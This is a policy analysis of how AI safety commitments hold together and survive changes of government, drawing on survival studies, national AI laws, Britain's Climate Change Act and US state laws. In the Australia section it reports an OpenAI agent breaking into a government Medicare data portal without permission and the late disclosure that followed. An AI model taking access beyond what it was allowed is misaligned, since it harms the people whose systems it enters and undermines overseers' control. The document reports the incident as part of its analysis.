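| Instruments | Whether the tools serve the aim and work together | Each agency runs its own programmes | Separate plans and rules, some issued jointly |

In both countries the frame is ahead of the instruments. This is common because a speech can change the frame, while changing the instruments takes money from somebody. It also explains why coordination devices disappoint people who expect one of them to do everything. A statute can secure involvement for decades without changing the instruments, and budget power would matter for changing them.

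*Pathways to policy integration* (Cejudo and Trein, 2022) adds that the process never finishes. Officials, experts and interest groups in each field keep pulling policy back towards their own priorities at every stage from drafting to evaluation. Cejudo and Trein write that where formal joint structures are hard to create, governments might end up with services that share information but don't make decisions together. That describes the nanotechnology initiative fairly well.

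### The case against coherence as an aim

Researchers often assume that coherence is valuable. The summary of Dzebo, Shawoo and Browne's *Does policy coherence make national implementation of global sustainability agendas more successful?* (2025) calls it "vital" for global sustainability goals, though difficult to achieve. Faus Onbagi and Dombrowsky (2026), in *Constructing policy (in)coherence in Germany's energy transition and impacts on (in)equality*, complain that even studies that consider politics often treat coherence as good in itself.

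The fullest challenge comes from the political scientist Paul Cairney. His 2025 paper in *Policy Sciences*, *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)*, compiles the requirements for coherent policy given in 705 texts from two earlier reviews. The list has eleven headings, including steady attention from leaders, solutions that work as intended and agreed measures of success, and no real government could meet them all.

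The list also contradicts itself, because some of its requirements call for a strong centre that makes everyone follow one plan, and others for local bodies that are free to adapt it. A policy can look coherent to the ministry that wrote it but chaotic to the local council that has to combine it with ten others. Separate departments exist for good reasons, including expertise and, in some cases, their own democratic mandate. Goals may conflict simply because citizens want different things and have given different bodies the job of pursuing them.

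Cairney also observes that when goals compete, economic growth and national security usually win. This should worry anyone who cares about AI safety, because the quickest way to make a strategy coherent is to drop the goal that conflicts with the others. A plan to build as much AI as possible as fast as possible, with no safety chapter, could easily pass all three tests.

Much of this argument, however, is against perfect coherence. Coherence as used here only rules out contradictory goals, so two ministries can regularly disagree about priorities and still meet that standard.

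Candel objects that bringing policies together around one problem takes staff and attention from other problems, and can separate policies that had been joined around something else. A merged department may also become a new silo. Some overlap helps governments notice and manage risks. Howlett and colleagues give the example of several programmes that all help to offset poverty or illness. Citing Jordan and Halpin's *The Political Costs of Policy Coherence* (2006), a study of rural policy in Scotland, Candel concludes that a government may sometimes do better to settle for less integration.

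Policy integration also has benefits. In *The expediency of policy integration*, Candel reports that Finnish farmers found environmental schemes at odds with the rest of farm policy and with their own work, and that the schemes functioned poorly as a result. The paper also mentions Brazil's Zero Hunger programme, which combined several policy fields and is often credited with reducing hunger in the early 2000s, though Candel calls such evidence anecdotal.

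### Where the objections hold for safety work

There is a strong case for leaving goals in conflict when one body would otherwise have to both promote a technology and judge its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress split it and gave safety to a separate regulator so that the two jobs would no longer compete. The same reasoning applies to an AI institute that must both test companies' models and defend those companies against foreign rules. But someone has to settle the disputes that follow. If one ministry tells a developer to publish a model and another tells it to wait, the developer needs to know which instruction to follow.

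Overlap is most useful in testing. If two institutes each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of those models get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If half of each institute's misses instead come from a shared blind spot, such as a type of attack that neither looks for, about 11 percent get past both. If they run identical tests and make identical mistakes, the second institute catches nothing the first missed. Institutes that want to catch each other's errors should therefore share their findings but keep some of their methods different.

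The same overlap is dangerous in an emergency, because if three agencies can each ask a developer to withdraw a model, each may wait for another to act. Reporting rules also need to be consistent, because companies that must report the same incident to three offices in three formats will be tempted to say as little as they can.

The time spent on coordination matters most when safety staff are scarce. If each of an institute's 40 researchers spends one day a week in meetings with other ministries, the institute loses the work of eight people. A common format for test results might be worth that time, but a joint strategy with every ministry probably wouldn't be.

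None of these objections justifies a lack of congruence between goals and instruments. A government that promises to keep dangerous models away from the public but has no instrument for doing so isn't respecting a disagreement or keeping a useful backup.

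## Which commitments survive a change of government

A government can give a safety promise money, staff and a suitable policy instrument, but it can't guarantee that its successor will keep them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Voters are unlikely to want this problem solved completely, since they sometimes elect a new government to undo what the old one did. But if companies expect a rule to lapse after the next election, they have less reason to prepare for it now.

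### How the chance of repeal weakens a rule today

Suppose a law will require AI developers to test their models from 2029, and an election is due in 2028. A developer can build a testing laboratory now for $10 million. If it waits, it will pay $16 million for a rushed build if the law survives the election, and nothing if the winners repeal it. If the chance of repeal is *p*, the expected cost of waiting is $16 million × (1 − *p*).

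| Chance of repeal | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $14.4 million | Build now |
| 30 percent | $11.2 million | Build now |
| 40 percent | $9.6 million | Wait |
| 60 percent | $6.4 million | Wait |

The developer switches to waiting once the chance of repeal passes 37.5 percent, so at 40 percent it waits even though the law will probably survive. Opponents can therefore weaken a law without repealing it, by making repeal look likely enough. Waiting can also make repeal more likely, because a company that has already paid for its laboratory gains less from repeal than one that hasn't.

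In practice, a developer may want the laboratory anyway, because its customers ask for test results or another country requires them.

One common remedy is to put a body that ministers don't direct in charge of the rule. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) explains that such bodies reassure investors because they don't share the government's temptation to change the rules later. But if ministers can easily abolish the body, they can still escape the commitment that way. Ministers have decent reasons to keep that power, since agencies make mistakes and priorities change.

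### How researchers measure survival

Most of the evidence comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the risk that something will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how that risk changes with circumstances such as a new president.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied the method to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013, and *Between Two Fires* later included amendments as well. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, applied it to federal agencies listed in the US government's official manual. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark US laws and summarised the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). Good Authority, a political science site, reports the peak risk Ragusa found. Greasley and Hanretty studied British bodies that work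 at arm's length from ministers.

| Study | What it followed | What counts as an end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Between Two Fires* | US executive orders issued 1949–2013 | A later order revokes it | 31 percent revoked; 21 percent amended |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a new name, location and function together | 251 ended (59 percent) |
| Ragusa | Landmark US laws passed 1951–2006 | Congress repeals at least one provision | Risk peaks at 13 percent |
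| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British public bodies, 1985–2008 | Abolition, merger, split or replacement | 420 ended (58 percent) |

The similar British and American percentages are a coincidence. The British study covers less than half as many years, and it includes advisory committees, which Lewis left out. (Lewis prints 62 percent for the American agencies, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent.)

Even so, both studies contradict the old belief that government agencies last forever. A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman gave that belief some support, finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. Lewis points out that Kaufman's sample left out any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it favoured agencies that survived.

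*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked spending programmes instead of organisations. It found that federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 also ended fairly often.

### Legal form and insulation

American agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action, according to Lewis. Two plausible reasons are that Congress has to agree to abolish a statutory agency, and that such an agency has more opportunity to win supporters on the committees that wrote its law and approve its funding.

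The comparison probably overstates the effect of the statute itself. A statute needs a majority in both chambers, while a president can create an agency that hardly anyone else wants, so statutory agencies start with more support. Lewis controlled for whether an agency was temporary and had its own line in the budget, but not for how popular it was. A statute would therefore not necessarily halve an unpopular AI institute's risk of being abolished.

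Insulation means keeping an agency out of reach of current politicians, for example by giving its board members fixed terms. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) considers how this affects later presidents. If insulated agencies also last longer, each new president inherits more agencies that are hard to direct.

In Britain, regulators were about half as likely to be abolished in any given year as bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups. Expert advisory bodies were about three-quarters as likely to be abolished as those representative bodies, though that difference could be due to chance. Organisations with their own staff and executive functions also lasted longer than advisory committees. Greasley and Hanretty expected regulators to be safer because abolishing one damages a government's reputation for keeping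 its word.

### Changes of party

An executive order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president belongs to the other party. Most orders therefore stay formally in force even under a president from the other party. In 2017 President Trump revoked eleven of President Obama's orders and amended two, according to *Between Two Fires*, and in 2009 Obama had revoked nine of President George W. Bush's and amended four.

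Many revocations of executive orders have little to do with politics. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, and the White House called them obsolete or inactive. These revocations make up nearly a quarter of all those in Thrower's data, and her main results are weaker without them.

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. It was highest after a complete switch, when one party had controlled both at the agency's creation and the other party now did. Such an agency was about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

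In Congress, too, Berry, Burden and Howell found that programmes were more likely to end when the party balance had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Ragusa estimates that divided government cuts the risk of repeal by 25 percent, and that the risk is 20 percent lower if the party that passed the law still controls a chamber. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) lists 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012. Repeals were especially likely when a party took both chambers after a long time in the minority.

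Ragusa found that the risk of an American law being repealed rises for about ten years before it starts to fall. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of an American agency being closed peaks after about five years. They explain this with a model in which politicians learn over time whether an agency works. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, politicians wait until they have seen enough of its failures. If a new AI law behaves like the laws in Ragusa's data, its highest risk of repeal will come well after its first election.

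### When the name survives but the effect doesn't

Counting repeals is a poor way to measure whether laws lose their effect. Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed a single provision, which made longer laws more likely to qualify. In 2010 he put the chance that Congress would repeal some part of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, at 52 to 69 percent, depending on who won the next elections. In 2011 Congress repealed a provision on tax forms for business purchases, with support from both parties. This met Ragusa's definition of a repeal but didn't affect anyone's health insurance.

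Larger parts of the law also disappeared. Scheffler (2024) calls these provisions "ghosts". Congress repealed two of them, a tax on expensive health plans and a long-term care insurance programme, before either took effect. Scheffler attributes the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", which arise when the choices that help a law pass also make it easier to dismantle. A late start date, for example, can win over reluctant legislators, but it gives opponents years to remove a provision before anyone has benefited from it.

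Counts of surviving agencies have the opposite problem, because they can miss large changes in what an agency does. The British Food Standards Agency, founded in 2000 after a series of food scares, seemed likely to close when a new government took office in 2010. It survived, so a count would record it as a success, but ministers took away its work on food labelling and on checking that food is what it is sold as. When horse meat was later found in ready meals labelled as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

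The renamed American AI institute would be harder to classify as surviving or ended. Lewis would count it as surviving because it stayed inside the same agency when its name and tasks changed. By Greasley and Hanretty's reasoning, it ended, because a new name that signals a break makes outsiders judge the body afresh. Neither classification would show whether the institute still tests models.

The effect of a policy can also outlast its text. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the army had scrapped much of the equipment, so the revocation made no practical difference. Orders that move or dispose of government property are also less likely to be revoked than others (21 percent against 30 percent). A duty that officials have to keep enforcing, such as the reporting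 duty in Executive Order 14110, is more fragile.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. Trump had vetoed the defence act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him. The AI act set up an advisory committee, a network of research institutes and a White House office to coordinate federal research. It also required NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

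The Act has since outlasted two changes of president, from Trump to Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025, while Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. That seems to confirm Lewis's finding about statutes, but the two measures also differ in content. The Act gives money and tasks to researchers and federal agencies. The order required companies to hand over information, so it had opponents that the Act never had.

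Two older executive orders are a better comparison because, like the Act, they put no duties on companies. In February 2019 Trump ordered federal agencies to give priority to AI research, and in December 2020 he ordered them to list their own uses of AI and follow a set of principles. Biden kept both orders. Three executive orders and one statute are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the legal form of an AI policy matters less than whether the next president objects to it.

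Even the statute protects fairly little. NIST published its risk framework in January 2023, as the Act required. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove some social topics from the framework. It could do this without changing the Act, which requires a framework but leaves most of its content to NIST. The Act also authorised spending only up to 2025, and an authorisation allows Congress to provide the money but doesn't require it to. The initiative ends after ten years unless Congress extends it.

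### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts duties on companies. Developers of the most powerful models must find and reduce the risks those models pose. Companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as health care and lending must manage its risks, and companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after it impeached President Yoon Suk-yeol for declaring martial law. Yoon's opponent Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, and the Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

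The Act survived a bitter change of government, but this was an easy test. Lee's Democratic Party already had a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed, and members of both main parties voted for it, so Lee inherited a law that his own party had helped to write. We would expect such a law to last, given Ragusa's estimates.

The new government still had a lot of influence over what the Act would do, because the Act left the definition of a powerful model to a decree that Lee's government wrote. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the same as in Biden's order. A lower threshold would have covered more models without any change to the Act.

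Lee's government also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. A grace period is reasonable while companies learn new rules, and it need not weaken the Act permanently. But the largest fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is tiny next to the $10 million cost of the laboratory in the earlier example, so it would hardly matter to a large developer, even one certain that the law would last. If such companies comply, it will be because of their reputation or their relations with the government.

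The Act has kept to its timetable, but nobody can yet tell whether it has changed what developers do. The first real evidence will be how the government treats a company that breaks the rules after the grace period ends.

### Amendment and delay of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants or decides on loans, were due in August 2026. Those for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, were due a year later.

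In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed.

| Part of the Act | Original start | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
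| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The main argument for the delay was that companies were supposed to use detailed technical standards to show that they complied, and the European standards bodies had not finished them. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law required, and a wrong guess would have hurt small companies most. On this view, the delay protects the Act from a failed start that might have discredited it.

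The delay still reasonably counts as a weakening, partly because some of the lost effect is permanent. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.) A hiring program that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it may never have to.

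The delay also affects how seriously companies will take the next deadline, in December 2027. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent its money 16 months early, while a competitor that ignored the date lost nothing. Parliament and the member states limited the damage by setting fixed dates. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it judged the standards ready, or by a final date at the latest, which would have left companies uncertain for longer.

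A change of government does not explain the delay very well. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, but worries about Europe's competitiveness had spread well beyond the right. A government can also break its own promises when keeping them proves more burdensome than it expected.

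Strong veto points didn't prevent the delay either. Amending the Act took a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of most member states. If any of the three had refused, the high-risk rules would have started on the original date, so the default favored the Act's defenders. The amendments postponed those rules but kept them, and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

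The EU AI Act has so far held up better for the most capable models than for hiring and lending. Its duties for general-purpose models started on time, so developers had already begun to comply when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which cover hiring and lending. Those rules had not started, and it is easier to postpone a duty that nobody has had to meet. The repealed parts of the Affordable Care Act fit the same pattern.

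### How far the American findings apply elsewhere

Most of these numbers come from the United States, where repealing a law, like passing one, usually takes the House, the Senate and the president, and a minority in the Senate can block many bills. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law within a year or so. A statute therefore probably protects an agency less in Britain than in the United States, and a new party in power is probably a greater threat to the agency.

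Greasley and Hanretty found that British public bodies were no more likely to be closed under a government whose politics were far from those of the government that created them. The closing government's own politics mattered more, since right-wing governments closed more bodies in most years, whoever had created them.

They offer three possible explanations. British governments may not design agencies to serve their own party. The two main parties may hold back from closing agencies because each expects the other to retaliate when it returns to power. Or agencies may adapt to new ministers just enough to stay open. If the last explanation is right, the result is less comforting for safety commitments, because a testing body could survive every election by dropping whatever the new minister disliked.

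The evidence is also narrow, because power passed from one party to another only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997. Greasley and Hanretty used each year's budget speech to measure political distance, so they could also include shifts while one party stayed in office, but that is a weaker test than several changes of government would be.

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) found a different result for British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies carry out a department's work, and Greasley and Hanretty had left them out because they are closer to ministers. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Good performance did not protect an agency, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were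 somewhat safer.

The two results are compatible if distance from ministers protects a body. In that case, the executive agencies are the better guide to how Britain's AI Security Institute will fare, because it sits inside a ministry, depends on public money and is often in the news. A new minister renamed it and narrowed its remit within eight months of the 2024 election.

Coalition governments are a bigger gap in the evidence. In countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, a party that helped to pass a law often stays in office after an election and can defend it from inside the next cabinet. That might make commitments last longer, but this can't be tested with the British or American data. South Korea's case doesn't help much either, because the country has a strong president and a single-chamber legislature, and opposing parties controlled them when the AI Basic Act passed.

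## Political support for a commitment after its authors leave office

A law's legal form determines which votes its opponents need to repeal it. Whether they seek those votes, and whether anyone opposes them, depends on who has come to rely on the law since it passed.

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows American reforms after enactment to find out why some lasted. Its cases cover taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as reforms for the general public that lacked powerful backers, which makes them a useful comparison for AI safety.

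Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the group of officials, legislators and lobbyists who ran the old policy, and lead people to invest in the new one, so that going back would cost them money.

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then deregulated the industry in stages, and the board closed at the end of 1984, so an airline that wanted its protected routes back had no agency left to lobby. Meanwhile, airlines had rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and low-cost carriers had started up that could not have existed under the old rules. Several large airlines later went bankrupt and passengers complained about the service, but Congress never restored control of fares and routes.

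In 1996 Congress tried something similar with farm subsidies. The existing payments rose when crop prices fell, and Congress replaced them with fixed payments that were supposed to shrink over seven years. But the farm lobby and the congressional agriculture committees stayed in place, and Congress had only suspended the old subsidy laws. When prices fell in 1998, Congress voted for emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies tied to prices.

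Both reforms were statutes, so legal form can't explain why only one lasted. Investment may not fully explain it either, because airlines build hubs only if they expect deregulation to continue. A reform that already looks likely to last attracts investment, which makes it more likely to last.

In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, Kamarck observes that reforms are usually unpopular at first because they disturb existing power, and that their leaders have often left office before the benefits arrive.

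### How a policy builds or loses support

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics. It can build support through several channels:

- **Benefits.** People defend money and services they receive. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, a "tremendous political success", although it did not spread to other groups as some of its sponsors had hoped.
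- **Sunk investment.** Companies that have paid to adapt to a rule lose some of that money if it goes.
- **Expertise.** Officials and consultants learn to run the policy, and can explain what would stop working without it.
- **Public expectation.** People come to see a protection as normal. Most patients now assume that a new medicine has gone through trials, so a politician who wanted to sell untested ones would have a lot of explaining to do.

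The first three channels mostly create an instrument constituency, while public expectation can also win support from people with no direct stake in the policy.

Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold and others produce opposition that wears them down. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three ways in which a policy can undermine its own support. Organised groups may suffer losses they did not expect. Politicians may exploit voters' tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. And alternatives may emerge that did not exist, or that nobody took seriously, when the policy began.

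A law on testing AI models could lose support in all three ways. Small developers might find the tests far more expensive than promised and campaign against them. An opposition party might tell voters that the law is keeping a popular product out of the country. Someone might propose compulsory insurance as a cheaper substitute and win over people who had supported the tests. Jacobs and Weaver offer a framework with illustrations and hypotheses, but they don't show how often policies fail in these ways.

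### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is one of the most ambitious attempts to commit future governments to reducing a long-term risk. It originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to 100 percent, or "net zero", which means that removals must balance any remaining emissions.

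Ministers must also set a legal cap on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about 12 years before it starts, so each government inherits caps from its predecessors and sets them for its successors. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers must reply to those reports and publish plans for staying within the budgets.

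The Act sets no fine for a government that misses a budget, but campaigners can take ministers to court. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court found that a Conservative government's plans fell short of the Act's requirements, and ministers had to revise them.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and its emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, faster after 2008 than before. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the Act, because the recession that began in 2008 made the first budget easy to meet, and a carbon tax on power stations and cheaper wind power helped displace coal. Ministers may have adopted some of those policies to meet the budgets, but there is no way to observe what would have happened without the Act. There is better evidence that the procedure worked. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments all set carbon budgets, the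 committee kept reporting, and judges enforced the duty to plan.

The Act began with support from all the main parties. In October 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for it and five against, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*. The Labour government had agreed to legislate only under heavy pressure, some of it from the Conservative leader, David Cameron. The change of government in 2010 was an easy test, much like South Korea's in 2025, because Cameron, the new prime minister, had asked for the law. Later Conservative governments also backed the Act, and Theresa May's introduced the net zero target, as Wallace (2025) notes in *Tory leader pledges to scrap UK climate law*.

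That agreement ended in 2025. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, gave up the net zero target and then, in October, promised to repeal the whole Act if her party wins a majority at the next general election, due by August 2029, according to Ward, a critic of the pledge at the London School of Economics. The case for repeal in *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) rests partly on high electricity prices and partly on court challenges that raised the cost of big projects such as the HS2 railway. Supporters of the Act blame gas prices for much of the electricity bill. The complaint about the courts is harder for them to answer, because the legal duties that let campaigners hold ministers to the Act also created opposition to it.

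Murray reports in *'A terrible decision for business'* that business groups reacted angrily to the pledge and warned of lost investment and jobs. Patashnik's theory would predict this reaction from companies that had invested because of the law. But it did not stop the party from making the pledge. The Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025) connects the law to Cameron's attempt to improve the party's image. If so, some of the Conservatives' support depended on an electoral strategy that a later leader could drop.

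In the 2026–27 session of Parliament, an MP has since introduced a private member's bill to repeal the Act (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026). Such bills rarely become law without the government's help. The next election will be the first real test of whether the Act can survive under a party that wants to repeal it.

### Who would defend AI safety commitments

AI safety has a harder time finding defenders than climate policy, which wind farm owners have a financial interest in supporting. Suppose a testing rule costs five developers $40 million each a year and spares the public $1 billion in expected damage. The benefit is five times the cost, but shared among 300 million people it comes to a little over $3 each, while each developer could save $40 million a year by lobbying successfully against the rule. The people whom the rule protects from an accident also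 never find out that they would have been victims.

Several groups might still defend such a rule.

| Group | Why it might defend the rule | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The rule pays for their work, and they know what the tests find | There are few of them, and those paid by developers may prefer easy tests |
| Insurers | Test results and incident reports help them to price risks | They can refuse to cover losses from AI |
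| Developers that already comply | Repeal would spare their rivals a cost that they have paid | They may oppose any update that costs them more |
| Security agencies | They get an early look at dangerous models | They care less about other harms, and much of their work is secret |
| The public | People fear accidents and misuse | Attention fades between incidents |

Developers that comply are the closest match to the airlines in Patashnik's account, but only if they spent money they would not otherwise have spent. Security agencies may be the most dependable defenders, because they keep their staff and their access to ministers when governments change. But they are likely to preserve only the part of a commitment that matters to them, as the American government's turn towards the National Security Agency in 2026 suggests.

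### Australia before and after the Medicare breach

Australia shows what public attention can add, since its government changed course twice within a year without losing an election. In 2024 the Labor government issued a voluntary safety standard and proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI uses, including testing and human oversight. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against the mandatory guardrails and preferred to rely on existing laws, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

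The government followed that advice in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported that the plan prioritised attracting investment in data centres. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision on guardrails a major reversal. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported that responses to the government's own consultation had also influenced the plan. The guardrails had never taken effect, so no company had invested in complying with them and no official had a job enforcing them.

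The plan did set up an AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* assigns it to test models and advise existing regulators, which would remain responsible for harms in their own fields. Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reports that the Business Council of Australia had asked for such an institute, whereas the safety measure the government dropped would have put duties on companies.

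In July 2026 Australia turned back towards binding rules. In a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory national standards and a new Office of AI in his own department. Most of the specific promises concerned copyright and the power and water that data centres use. Artists, media companies and households worried about their electricity bills could see what they stood to gain. The Attorney-General's Department listed further plans, including a legal "duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their products safely. But the speech did not propose outside testing of the most capable models.

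By then an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website without the government knowing. On 18 June the agent took information without permission from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government in September. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) described the breach as adding to an effort already under way.

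On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator and a much more specific set of duties for developers of frontier models:

- They would have to keep their models secure during development and use, and report incidents quickly, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with what the developer intended, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).
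- They would have to publish their safety frameworks and accept independent evaluations, as White explains in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.
- The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and the regulator could penalise companies that refused them. The government also accepted advice to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps against harm by one's own model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

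Albanese had promised mandatory standards two months before he learned of the breach, although headlines presented all this as a response to it. The breach can explain at most the later addition of testing and incident reports for frontier models. Even for that, it may not have been the only reason, since politicians elsewhere were also growing more willing to regulate AI that September.

Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor, and no personal data leaked. The breach still mattered politically because the public learned of it, which happened only because OpenAI disclosed it, three months late. A duty to report incidents may therefore help sustain its own political support, since each serious report reminds voters why the duty exists. But it could weaken that support if companies file hundreds of trivial reports and people stop paying attention.

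The new plan has one large organised supporter, the union movement. ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement by the national trade union federation, says that unions have campaigned for AI rules since 2024. It also connects the plan to 850 job cuts that the airline Qantas announced the same day. Unions have a mass membership that safety researchers lack, but they want protection for jobs as well as secure models. Their support might weaken if the regulator handled cyberattacks well but did nothing about layoffs.

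The government also has reasons to be lenient. AAP's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) reports that the government is counting on AI to raise productivity, and quotes security expert Olivia Shen's warning that companies can leave a market as small as Australia's more easily than a large one. The government has not yet set the penalties. Shen suggests that its planned duty of care for social media, with fines of up to A$109.2 million, may be a guide, but AAP doubts that fines that size would trouble the largest developers.

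Albanese expects to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Labor has governed throughout, so the Australian case is evidence on how a commitment can regain support, but it does not yet test whether the commitment would survive a new government.

### State laws and federal attempts to override them

A safety commitment can also get support from other governments that have made similar ones. In the United States, California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Its amended version resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an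 incident. Neither law gives a public laboratory the right to test a model before release.

Congress could override both state laws with a federal statute, which is called pre-emption. In the summer of 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt that November, which also failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

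The usual list of interest groups that defend a commitment leaves out the state attorneys general. Many of them had no particular attachment to AI safety but wanted to protect their states' power to make laws. State commitments therefore have broader support than the same rules would have as federal regulations.

In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

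The draft still offered more than the 2025 ban, which proposed no federal safety duties in return. The state laws probably helped, because they gave their supporters something to bargain with. The laws also made a federal standard more attractive to developers, who would rather follow one set of rules than several.

By December, according to Transformer, three major proposals, including Trahan's revised bill, would leave stronger state laws in place, but none has passed. In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had found more willingness to regulate but no quick route to a law. The Democrats' gains in the November elections may help, though Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects they could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork.

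### When several jurisdictions protect a commitment

Duplicate laws, like duplicate testing institutes, protect best against failures that do not hit all of them at once. Suppose California and New York each have a 30 percent chance of repealing their laws within ten years, and their decisions are independent. The chance that both laws disappear is 9 percent. If there is also a 25 percent chance that Congress overrides both laws, the chance of losing both rises to 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.09), or about 32 percent. A third state with a similar law would lower the chance of losing them all to about 27 percent, but adding more states could not bring it below 25 percent.

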